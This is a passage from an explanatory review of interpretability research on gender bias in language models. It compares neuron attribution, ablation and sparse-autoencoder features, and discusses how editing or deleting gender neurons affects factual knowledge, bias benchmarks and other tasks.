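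This chain is plausible, and the attention neuron is its clearest link because it responds strongly in both directions. But we can't tell from the two sentences whether any of these neurons is specific to stereotypes, or what activates them in texts without people.

### Two neurons that score high for gender and everything else

The same search found neurons 7003 and 4090 of layer 2, the two that fire on the marker at the start of every text. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons of this kind "general neurons", although at one point their paper describes this pair as the "top two gender neurons". Zeroing both cut reading comprehension accuracy from 63.5 to 31.5 per cent and also caused the collapse in arithmetic mentioned earlier.

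They traced the damage in a single sum, "3+5=". Without the two neurons, the model answered 1 instead of 8. A neuron in layer 19 that promotes "eight" fell from an activation of 3.79 to 0.48, and the activations of two earlier neurons, for "five" and "three", changed sign. As a check, they edited a neuron in layer 4 that had also scored highly for the nurse sentence. This changed the activations of the "five" and "three" neurons by an average of only 0.8 per cent, and the answer remained 8.

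The general neurons seem to respond to no particular concept, so they aren't polysemantic in the sense of responding to several, even though gender, reading and arithmetic all depend on them. The start marker comes before the rest of the text, and a model like Llama processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The neurons' activations at the marker are therefore the same whether the prompt concerns a nurse, a guard or a sum, and carry no information about which gender to predict.

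Research on compressing models gives a more specific reason to regard neuron 7003 as infrastructure. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that zeroing a single weight in Llama-7B cut the model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights reduced it by less than one percentage point. The single weight's coordinates place it in the output vector of neuron 7003 in layer 2, so it apparently belongs to the same neuron.

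The weight creates an enormous value in the running representation, which stays the same size through the later layers whatever the prompt. Overall, this suppresses very common words. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the model's top prediction changed from "cold", at 81.4 per cent, to "the", at 9.0 per cent. If the neuron raises the probability of "woman" in the same way, by suppressing words like "the", it would also raise the probability of "man" or "cold".

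The weight must also act in other ways, because restoring the enormous value where it first appears recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. Neuron 4090 doesn't appear in the study's list of such weights. Other models may also lack an equivalent. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the effect in two Olmo models, but removing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. A weight with the same role could still exist in those two models, since the largest weight isn't always the most important.

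### Choosing fifty neurons to edit

Yu and Ananiadou designed an editing method to address the problem of general neurons. They first use the quick scores to select 50 feed-forward value neurons, 50 attention value neurons and 50 query neurons, excluding any that act mainly at the start marker. Then they mask each remaining neuron in turn, measure the change in both gender bias and arithmetic performance, and choose 50 neurons to edit. The slower causal test therefore covers at most 150 neurons instead of nearly half a million.

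The results compare the original and edited versions of five models. The WinoGender gap measures how differently a model treats paired sentences that differ in gender, so lower is better. The StereoSet figure is the combined score.

| Model | StereoSet | WinoGender gap | Reading (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 58.5 → 61.6 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 63.5 → 63.5 | 51.9 → 52.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 → 61.0 | 1.16 → 1.05 | 66.0 → 66.5 | 2.4 → 2.8 |
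| Llama2-7B | 58.9 → 58.9 | 1.02 → 0.84 | 63.5 → 63.0 | 55.0 → 55.1 |
| Llava-7B | 60.0 → 60.3 | 1.17 → 1.10 | 67.0 → 67.0 | 26.4 → 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 59.9 → 61.4 | 0.98 → 0.79 | 65.5 → 65.5 | 84.3 → 83.4 |

The edits did little damage but also removed little bias. The WinoGender gap fell by 6 to 19 per cent, and the StereoSet score didn't improve in Llama2-7B. Fine-tuning on sentences that reverse the stereotypes reduced bias more on both measures in all five models, though it usually lowered accuracy somewhat on other tasks. Arithmetic is a weak test for damage because the method already avoids neurons that affect it. Reading comprehension is a better test because the method doesn't use it to select neurons.

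Editing the 50 neurons with the highest scores, without the filters, severely damaged the models. In Llama-7B, arithmetic accuracy fell to 2.0 per cent and reading comprehension to 28.5 per cent, but the edited model had the best StereoSet score of any method tested on that model, 70.4. In Llama2-7B, the same approach cut the WinoGender gap from 1.02 to 0.14 but reduced arithmetic accuracy to zero. A broken model can score well on these bias tests because it no longer distinguishes between the sentences in a pair.

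None of the tests checked whether the edited models still linked "sister" with "she". Veloso and Schütze used ablations to examine this question.

### Where the credit goes wrong

An attribution score describes a neuron's part in particular predictions, so scores from prompts about gender can't show that a neuron also helps with legal text, as in the two-neuron example. The choice of prompt matters even when the topic is fixed. Across the 17 templates Vig and colleagues used, "she" was between 2.5 and 45 times as likely as "he" after the word "woman". A neuron's score could vary just as widely between "The woman said that" and "The woman ran because".

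Liu and colleagues found that rewording a prompt left most of the selected neurons unchanged. For ethnicity in BERT, about 11 of an average 14.6 neurons were the same across templates. They see this as evidence that their method is accurate. But when they changed the pair of groups or the type of adjective, the average overlap fell to 0.34 neurons. The method may therefore be finding neurons specific to one kind of judgement about one pair of groups, so a "gender neuron" found with insults might not matter for compliments.

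*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) addresses some of this variation by combining a neuron's scores across rewordings and languages and allowing for their uncertainty. This should remove neurons that matter only for one phrasing. It wouldn't necessarily remove the general neurons, because neurons that help with everything also score consistently. Yu and Ananiadou still found them near the top after averaging over 1,000 sentences.

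The result also depends on which output and which position in the sentence researchers examine. When Vig and colleagues measured the probability of "they" instead of "he" and "she", the effects in GPT-2 medium were smaller and more evenly spread across layers. They intervened at the profession word and found the strongest effects at the beginning of the network. Liu and colleagues examined the blank that BERT had to fill and found 56 per cent of its bias neurons in the last layer. The two findings are compatible, because a model has to process "nurse" before it can predict a gender.

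Changing the baseline can move credit from one prompt to another. The neuron in layer 20 of Llama-7B had activations of 1.09 for the nurse and −0.03 for the guard. Measured from zero, it contributes a lot to the nurse sentence and almost nothing to the guard sentence. Measured from the average of the two, 0.53, it is 0.56 above for the nurse and 0.56 below for the guard, so it seems equally important in both. Both baselines are valid, since measuring from zero shows what the neuron adds to the output and measuring from the average shows what distinguishes the two sentences.

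The general neurons are an extreme case. Zeroing them has a huge effect, so ablation gives them a lot of credit. Causal mediation would give no credit to their activity at the start marker, because replacing "nurse" with "man" doesn't change that activity. This is a strong argument for looking for neurons that carry gender by comparing two prompts that differ in gender, rather than by zeroing neurons.

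Scores for single neurons can also miss neurons that back each other up. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1, and "she" gets its full boost as long as their sum is at least 1. Zeroing either neuron alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although zeroing both removes the boost. Scaling the two together with integrated gradients would give each half the credit. Real models may contain such pairs. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that backups were one reason why switching off the neurons they studied for facts about people had little effect.

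Lists of top neurons can hide many small contributions. For questions about colours in Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found that the positive log-probability scores of all feed-forward neurons summed to 90.6, but negative scores cancelled nearly all of this, leaving a total of 4.9. The top 100 neurons summed to 6.1, which is more than the total but only about 7 per cent of the positive scores. A small group of neurons may still be necessary for a prediction even when thousands of others contribute to it. Zeroing the top 100 feed-forward and top 200 attention neurons for each question cut the probability of the right answer by 99.6 per cent.

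Finally, the methods rank components differently. Yu and Ananiadou ranked the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-7B by their direct contribution to gendered words and, separately, by how much bias fell when they masked each head. Only four heads appeared in both top-20 lists, though that is more than chance would predict, since two random lists would share fewer than one on average. The heads with the highest direct scores were concentrated in layers 15 to 31, while those found by masking were spread throughout the network. Head 7 of layer 18, which contains the gender neuron in the table, was one of the four and came first in the masking test. It is therefore a stronger candidate than a component that only one method found, though neither ranking shows what else the head does.

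## Deleting or changing gender neurons: what else breaks

Ablation switches a neuron off. Researchers can then test the changed model on text unrelated to gender, which can reveal side effects that attribution scores from gender prompts miss. These side effects matter in practice because many researchers delete gender neurons to reduce bias.

### Setting a neuron to zero or to its average

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero on every input, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some collection of texts. Either way, the neuron no longer carries information about the input, but the two methods leave the model in different states.

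The layer-20 neuron of Llama-7B is strongly active for the nurse sentence and almost inactive for the guard sentence. Zeroing it removes its push towards "woman" after "nurse" and hardly affects the guard sentence. Setting it to its average over the two sentences halves the push after "nurse" and adds a new push towards "woman" after "guard". The result also depends on which texts are used for the average. Over ordinary text, where such a neuron may rarely be active, the average could be close to zero, and the two methods would then give much the same result.

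The methods differ most for the general neurons of Llama-7B. Their activity at the start marker is the same on every prompt, so replacing it with its average at that position would change nothing.

### Changing tense, number and gender in a translation model

A researcher can also set a neuron to a chosen value to try to steer the output. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) did this with an English-Spanish translation model in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. In the encoder, the half that processes the English, they used a simple classifier to find the neurons that best predicted a property of the Spanish translation.

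To turn a masculine translation into a feminine one, they took a neuron's average activation for words with masculine translations, $\mu_1$, and for words with feminine ones, $\mu_2$, and set the neuron to

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Setting $\beta$ to −1 gives the feminine average, and more negative values go past it. A translation counted as a success if the translated word had the desired property.

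| Change | Neurons set | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Setting more neurons didn't help with gender. Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense is. A simpler explanation for gender may be that English nouns have no grammatical gender and a Spanish noun's gender is mostly fixed, so the model could often change the gender only by choosing another noun. This fits their examples, in which "questions relating to information" came out as either "cuestiones" (feminine) or "temas" (masculine), and "the interested parties" switched between "las partes" and "los partidos". "Los partidos" usually means political parties, so changing the gender also changed the meaning.

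The success rate doesn't measure that kind of damage. Pushing a number neuron too far turned "the interested parties" into "gran útil" (roughly "great useful"), which is singular, as intended, but meaningless. For tense, the best setting reduced quality only slightly, by about 2 points on BLEU, which scores similarity to a human translation out of 100.

### One to five units for French gender

Gender can also depend on very few units. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight 1,300-unit LSTMs on French Wikipedia and deleted the units one at a time. They tested whether the model still preferred "bleue" to "bleu" in sentences such as "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), where the masculine noun "sac" comes between the feminine "robe" and its adjective.

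In each model, Sukumaran and colleagues found between one and five units whose removal badly disrupted agreement, by over 40 per cent in some sentences with an interfering noun. In the model they describe most fully, unit 1098 mattered for both singular and plural nouns, and unit 870 only for plural ones. Deleting unit 958 also broke gender agreement, but mainly when other words separated the noun from its adjective. They conclude that this unit tracks sentence structure, so gender agreement depends on it even though it isn't a gender unit.

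The damage mostly affected feminine nouns. They infer that the models treat masculine as a default, stored diffusely in the weights, and explicitly mark only feminine. However, ablating a unit that encodes both genders could produce the same asymmetry. If the unit were strongly active for feminine nouns and close to zero for masculine ones, setting it to zero would make every noun look masculine.

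This is the best evidence that a few units can carry gender, and it doesn't contradict the translation results. Deleting a unit can disrupt how a model handles gender even if changing that unit alone can't control the gender it produces. The French model also has to store the gender of "robe" until it reaches the adjective, which creates training pressure for a dedicated memory. An encoder that reads English doesn't need one. Unit 870 combines gender with number, but whether the French units also encode related properties such as animacy is an open question.

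### Prompts that separate facts from stereotypes

Grammatical agreement has a right answer, so a model that gets worse at it has been damaged. A weaker ability to predict English pronouns may be an improvement, because a model that stops assuming that nurses are women is less biased. Veloso and Schütze built GKnow to distinguish damage from reduced bias. Each prompt gives one kind of clue to gender and calls for a different kind. There are five kinds, which make twenty combinations: a pronoun, an explicit word such as "woman", a name, a factual term such as "sister" and a stereotypical term such as "nurse".

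| Word to predict | From a factual clue | From a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] |
| Gender | The sister identifies as [female] | The nurse identifies as [female] |
| Name | The sister's name is [Mary] | The nurse's name is [Mary] |
| Factual term | Mary is a [mother] | The nurse is a [mother] |

Prompts that call for a stereotypical term, such as "Mary is a [nurse]", count as stereotypical regardless of the clue. The full collection has 91,490 prompts, and Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of them. The stereotypical terms include 40 occupations and 62 adjectives, such as "nurturing" and "stubborn".

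### The circuits for "sister" and "nurse"

Before deleting neurons, they looked for the circuit behind each kind of prompt. They used EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which scores connections instead of neurons. An edge $(u, v)$ carries the output of one component, $u$, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer, to a later component, $v$. The method compares each prompt with an altered version that calls for the other gender, and estimates how much the result would change if the edge carried the altered signal:

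$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

The first factor is the difference between $u$'s output on the altered prompt ($z'_u$) and on the original ($z_u$). The rest is the sensitivity of the loss $L$ to the input of $v$, averaged over $m = 5$ steps between the two prompts. They then added the highest-scoring edges to the circuit, 10,000 at a time, until it alone recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. A circuit of 100,000 edges has less than 7 per cent of all the edges.

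Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for predicting a pronoun after "sister" and after "nurse" had an overlap of 0.46. Two random selections of 7 per cent of the edges would have an overlap under 0.04. The three factual circuits for pronouns overlapped more with one another, at 0.57 to 0.67, so the stereotype circuit, for "nurse", is partly distinct. Changing the kind of answer made a larger difference, as the circuits for "she" and "female" had an overlap of only 0.14 for the same factual nouns.

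Veloso and Schütze also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table gives some of the results for Llama.

| Circuit found on | Tested on | Performance recovered | Tested task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun after "nurse" | Pronoun after "sister" | 87% | 88% |
| Pronoun after "sister" | Pronoun after "nurse" | 75% | 89% |
| Gender of "nurse" | Gender of "she" | 100% | 91% |
| Gender of "she" | Gender of "nurse" | 42% | 80% |

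The circuit for guessing a nurse's gender fully solved a factual task, completing "She identifies as" with "female", and did better than that task's own circuit. Veloso and Schütze explain that a circuit found on one task can happen to recover more of the model's behaviour on another. The search also stops at 80 per cent, so a task's own circuit isn't the best possible one.

In both pairs, the stereotype circuit works better on the factual task than the factual circuit does on the stereotype task. The stereotype circuit seems to contain most of what the factual task requires plus something extra, perhaps the step from an occupation to a gender. Size could also explain the asymmetry, because a harder task requires more edges, and a larger circuit will tend to work for more tasks. Both kinds of prompt end in the same answers, so the shared part has to include whatever turns "feminine" into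 the word "female". Heavy overlap is therefore unsurprising, and it leaves open whether someone editing the model could separate factual from stereotyped gender at an earlier stage.

### Deleting fifty neurons

To test single neurons, Veloso and Schütze ranked them as someone trying to remove bias would, by integrated gradients on prompts that ask for the gender of a stereotyped person. They then zeroed the top 10 or 50 and compared three answers: the expected word, its opposite and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). The table gives the results for 50 neurons in Llama. Each row adds up to about 100, so the figures are evidently shares of the probability given to the three words, not raw probabilities.

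| Prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotypical, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

On factual prompts, the deletion roughly halved the ratio of the right gender to the wrong one, from about 13:1 to 6:1. On stereotypical prompts, the ratio of the stereotypical gender to the other barely changed, falling from 2.3:1 to about 2:1. The deletion looks more selective when measured by the expected word alone, which lost 20.6 points on stereotypical prompts and 11.6 on factual ones, but nearly all the change on stereotypical prompts went to the neutral word.

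The shift to neutral words may be welcome for a nurse of unknown gender, but not for a sister. Before the deletion, the model ranked the expected word first on every factual prompt. Afterwards it ranked the wrong gender or the neutral word first in about one case in ten. The sample is small. The steps between the reported percentages imply only 80 stereotypical and 182 factual prompts. On stereotypical prompts, Olmo-7B lost less than this model, falling from 63.7 to 56.3 per cent. Its drop on factual prompts, from 90.1 to 82.8 per cent, was about as large as its drop on stereotypical ones.

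Deleting random neurons had no measurable effect. Veloso and Schütze also deleted neurons that ranked highly only for the stereotypical prompts, which moved no figure by more than about 0.3 points and made the expected word slightly more likely. The larger effects came from deleting the shared neurons. Of the 100 top neurons for a nurse's gender in Llama, 57 were also among the top 100 for a sister's; in Olmo, 76 were. The comparison somewhat favours the shared neurons, because a neuron with a very high score on one list is likely to reach the other too, which leaves the weaker ones as "stereotype-only". Selective parts of the circuit might also lie outside the feed-forward layers, since Llama's gender circuits run mainly through attention heads in the middle of the network.

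There was no single set of gender neurons. In Llama, the lists of neurons for predicting a nurse's pronoun and a nurse's gender had only 9 of 100 in common.

### Why a bias test would count the damage as success

If Veloso and Schütze had tested only stereotypical prompts, the deletion would have looked like a success. Llama ranked the stereotypical word first in 79 per cent of cases before the deletion and 52 per cent after. On the gender sentences of StereoSet, the share of the stereotyped word fell from 65.3 to 62.6 per cent, and that of the anti-stereotyped word rose from 26.3 to 27.6 per cent. These changes are not statistically significant, but they are in the direction of less stereotyping.

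DiFair, a collection of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, shows the problem clearly because only some of its sentences contain real clues to gender. Veloso and Schütze used it to measure the gap between the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine one. Deleting 50 neurons in Llama cut the gap from 6.5 to 2.2 points where the text gave no clue, which is an improvement. But it also cut the gap from 45.6 to 15.3 points where the text did give one and the gap should have stayed large. Both gaps shrank by about two thirds, so the deletion seems to have weakened gender as a whole.

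The contrast is even sharper in GPT-2 large. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) averaged the model's representations of 2,000 stereotypically female sentences into one vector and fed it back into the model as if it were a word. They then zeroed each neuron in turn and selected as "female" the neurons that changed the probabilities of words such as "she" and "mother" more than the probabilities of words such as "he" and "father". They found "male" neurons in the same way. To measure the effect, they gave the model short biographies and checked which gender's words it favoured. They also tested the model on IndiBias, a set of paired sentences about Indian stereotypes, where an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time.

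| Neurons deleted | Men identified correctly | Women identified correctly | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% | 61.3% |
| 1 "female" neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% | 57.0% |
| 11 "female" neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% | 50.1% |
| 11 "male" neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% | 50.3% |

Deleting the eleven "female" neurons made the model almost perfectly fair if judged only by the last column, but it also made the model treat nearly every woman as a man. Kavuri and colleagues present these results as separate successes, one in locating gender and the other in neutralising bias. One neuron's large effect doesn't mean that it held most of the model's information about women. The test only measures which gender's words are more probable in total, so a modest constant shift can reverse the result for almost everyone.

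Kavuri and colleagues also tried deleting whole clusters. They grouped neurons by their activation on the concept vector and zeroed the group with the largest average effect on the chosen words. With the setting labelled 33, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank from 3.3 to 2.2 points. This would count as an improvement on a fairness measure, but the model identified only 43 per cent of the men and 41 per cent of the women. They accept that these neurons link gender with pronouns as well as storing bias. The figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the labels count clusters or neurons. Average accuracy was also only 13 per cent at the setting labelled 100, whereas a model that had merely lost its information about gender should get about half of these two-way choices right.

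Many debiasing studies check for damage, usually with a language-modelling score. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that, for Llama-3.1 on stereotypes about professions, this score fell only marginally while bias fell substantially. On StereoSet, a model that called a sister "he" could still pass such a test, because it might still reject nonsense. In a more relevant check, You et al. deactivate the neurons they identified, ask the model to rewrite a sentence in a masculine, feminine or neutral form, and assess whether the rewritten sentence keeps its meaning.

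### States the network never meets

Deleting neurons can put a network in a state that never occurred in training. If a neuron is always strongly active after "nurse", for example, the network has never processed "nurse" with that neuron at zero. Later layers may then fail because their input is unfamiliar rather than because they depend on the neuron's information. Setting fifty neurons to zero at once makes such a state more likely. Mean ablation has the same problem, since a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10, with an average of 1, is never at 1. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge this weakness in both methods, and they repeated their tests with averages in place of zeros. The table gives the share of the expected word.

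| Model | Deletion | Stereotypical prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| | 50 neurons to zero | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| | 50 neurons to average | 61.5% | 88.2% |
| Olmo-7B | None | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| | 50 neurons to zero | 56.3% | 82.8% |
| | 50 neurons to average | 49.8% | 57.5% |

In Llama, replacing activations with their averages did much less harm than zeroing them, so part of the damage from zeroing may well be an artefact. In Olmo, using averages did far more harm than zeroing, especially on factual prompts. One possible reason is the constant push in the nurse and guard example. If the averages of these fifty neurons lean towards one gender, mean ablation adds that lean to every prompt, including those about the other gender. Consistent with this, the share of the wrong gender on Olmo's factual prompts rose from 8 to 25 per cent.

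The size of the damage therefore depends heavily on the method, so the fall from 91.5 to 79.9 per cent is not a reliable measure of how much factual knowledge these neurons contain. The direction of the effect is more certain, since the preference for the expected word weakened on both kinds of prompt, in both models and under both methods. The random deletions are a weaker control than they seem, because most random neurons are probably close to zero on a given prompt and zeroing them barely changes the network's computation. Fifty neurons with equally large activations but no connection to gender would make a better comparison.

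### Two kinds of gender, or gender and something else?

The GKnow results are good evidence that factual and stereotypical gender are entangled in these two models. They are much weaker evidence that gender neurons are polysemantic, because nearly all the tests concern gender. A neuron that did nothing but make feminine words more likely would produce the same pattern.

When Veloso and Schütze deleted just the top five neurons for predicting a stereotyped person's pronoun in Olmo, the total number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The model often no longer predicted a pronoun of any gender. At least some of these neurons therefore seem to affect grammar as well as gender, which is consistent with the logit-lens lists, where several "gender" neurons separate pronouns by case.

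Deleting general neurons could also weaken gendered predictions along with everything else, and Veloso and Schütze don't describe a step for filtering them out. StereoSet's unrelated words provide a rough check, because a broken model would choose them more often. In Llama, zeroing 50 neurons raised the share of unrelated words chosen only from 8.5 to 9.8 per cent. This change isn't statistically significant, so a general breakdown is unlikely. In Olmo, mean ablation raised the share from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent, so some of the loss of factual gender in that model probably reflects wider damage.

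NEAT's only measurements outside gender and social bias concern hate speech, and they came from deleting a different set of neurons. After Kavuri and colleagues deleted the ten neurons most associated with hate, the model ranked the correct last word of ten hateful sentences around 15,000th in a vocabulary of about 50,000. They regard this as proof that the neurons represent hate speech, but they didn't test ordinary sentences, so the model may have lost the ability to finish any sentence.

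## Learned features compared with neurons

Zeroing gender neurons in Llama-3.1-8B weakened the link between "sister" and "she" as well as the model's tendency to treat nurses as women. Some researchers have looked for a better unit to delete than the neuron. According to the theory of superposition, a layer stores concepts as overlapping directions, so a concept can have its own direction even without its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to recover these directions from a large sample of the first network's activations.

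### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations $x$ at one position in a text and computes a longer list of numbers, one for each feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The decoder uses these numbers to rebuild the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ is the pattern that detects feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction, a vector of length 1. The constants $b_d$ and $b_e$ shift the values. Training minimises

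$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activation, so the SAE learns to describe each input with only a few features. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more features than neurons could reconstruct the same activations in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

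The feature replaces the neuron as the unit of analysis. A researcher can read the texts that activate it, give it an attribution score, or delete it by subtracting $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activations. In the two-neuron example, an SAE that had found the three directions would represent a legal text with a single active feature, so deleting the gender feature wouldn't change that text's representation. Deleting neuron 1 weakened the text's legal signal by a quarter.

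In practice, the directions an SAE learns may not be the ones the model uses, because the SAE's training loss does not depend on what the model later does with the activations.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and closely studied one with 4,096 features. They argue that a typical feature is interpretable, and that several features have a specific causal role that no single neuron has. They take no position on whether the model is made of these features or the features are only a convenient description.

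Researchers first tried to train models whose neurons would each represent one concept, by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. Neurons still mixed concepts, and a small example shows why. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, never appear together, and each calls for a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but must give equal probability to the other three words when the neuron is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The mixed neuron gives better predictions, even though the network stores no overlapping directions.

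Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to a language model's design can't make all its neurons monosemantic. *Sparse Transformer* gives some reason to think that such changes can still help a lot. Its sparse model scored 87 per cent on the sorting test described earlier, while an ordinary model of the same width scored 67 per cent, so the gain came from sparsity and not from having more neurons. This result doesn't contradict the calculation, because neurons with several meanings can still do well on that test.

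### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct comparison of features and neurons for gender. The researchers used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses. The classifier's input was the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get the right answer from gender alone.

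They called their remedy SHIFT. They used integrated gradients to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, then looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero, including one that responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née". They kept a feature for words such as "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

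The test set for each version had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender when "nurse" counts as female and "professor" as male. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 per cent. The worst-group figure is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

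| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other figures. Because the four groups are equal in size, profession accuracy for male nurses and female professors is the overall profession accuracy minus the gender accuracy, plus 50. The original classifier got about three quarters of these people wrong. Removing 55 neurons raised its accuracy on them to only about 50%, which is no better than guessing. SHIFT brought it close to the oracle without balanced data.

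People can evidently make useful judgements about these features. Marks and colleagues also used labels from the balanced set to pick the 55 features that contributed most to gender predictions. Removing those features gave the same profession accuracy as SHIFT, 88.5 per cent, but a lower worst-group accuracy, 62.9 per cent.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the test with SAEs specialised in rare concepts and raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7 per cent. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated it in three language models, selecting features more efficiently. Profession accuracy was similar to SHIFT's, and gender accuracy was near 50 per cent.

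These experiments are good evidence that features can separate gender from profession, but they don't show that features can separate factual from stereotypical gender. Many features in the original circuit detected gendered pronouns or names, which would be explicit or factual clues in GKnow's terms. Removing these features does no harm in a classifier that only has to choose between "nurse" and "professor". In a model that writes text, removing them might weaken the link between "sister" and "she", just as deleting neurons did.

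### Why neurons did worse

Marks and colleagues couldn't run SHIFT on neurons as they had planned, because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to tokens in any sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it was relevant to gender or profession. So they chose the 55 neurons using the balanced set's labels, which SHIFT didn't use. Even with this advantage, the result was much worse than SHIFT's.

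They also asked people to rate how interpretable neurons and features were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Units rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for subject-verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features were easier to interpret than neurons in every row, especially the features that mattered most to the classifier. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, all recruited from one online group, so other raters might give different scores.

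The neurons did worse partly because Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, including coordinates of the attention output, the feed-forward output and the running representation. Unlike a hidden feed-forward unit, such a coordinate has no activation function that would make concepts more likely to line up with it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that single coordinates of the running representation were no more interpretable than random directions. We would expect a poor result from such units even if each hidden feed-forward neuron encoded a single concept.

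In the comparisons that used the balanced labels, Marks and colleagues set features to zero but set neurons to their averages, and these methods can have quite different effects. They also removed the same number of features and neurons, although a neuron and a feature may carry very different amounts of information about gender. Removing more than 55 neurons might have removed more of the bias, but it could also have done more damage to the information about profession.

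### Features that split, absorb one another or leave something out

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that SAEs suffer from feature splitting and absorption, which can make their features polysemantic too.

Splitting occurs when one concept in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for women might become separate features for women's names, the pronoun "she" and mothers. An analyst then has to find all of them to remove gender, and their number depends on the size of the dictionary. SHIFT removed 55 features, but splitting may not be the reason, because its SAEs covered several layers and the same concept can appear in each.

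The sparsity penalty can encourage absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a layer represents "sister" as the sum of a general female direction and a direction specific to that word, at right angles and each with a strength of 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$ on the word. A "sister" feature halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the activations perfectly on its own, with an activation of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to $1.41\lambda$.

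The general female feature no longer needs to respond to "sister", though it may still respond to "woman" and "she". Deleting the general feature would therefore leave the female part of "sister" in the other feature. The same could happen with "nurse", in which case the deletion would leave the stereotype in place. SHIFT kept the feature for nursing, so it could have left some gender information behind in this way.

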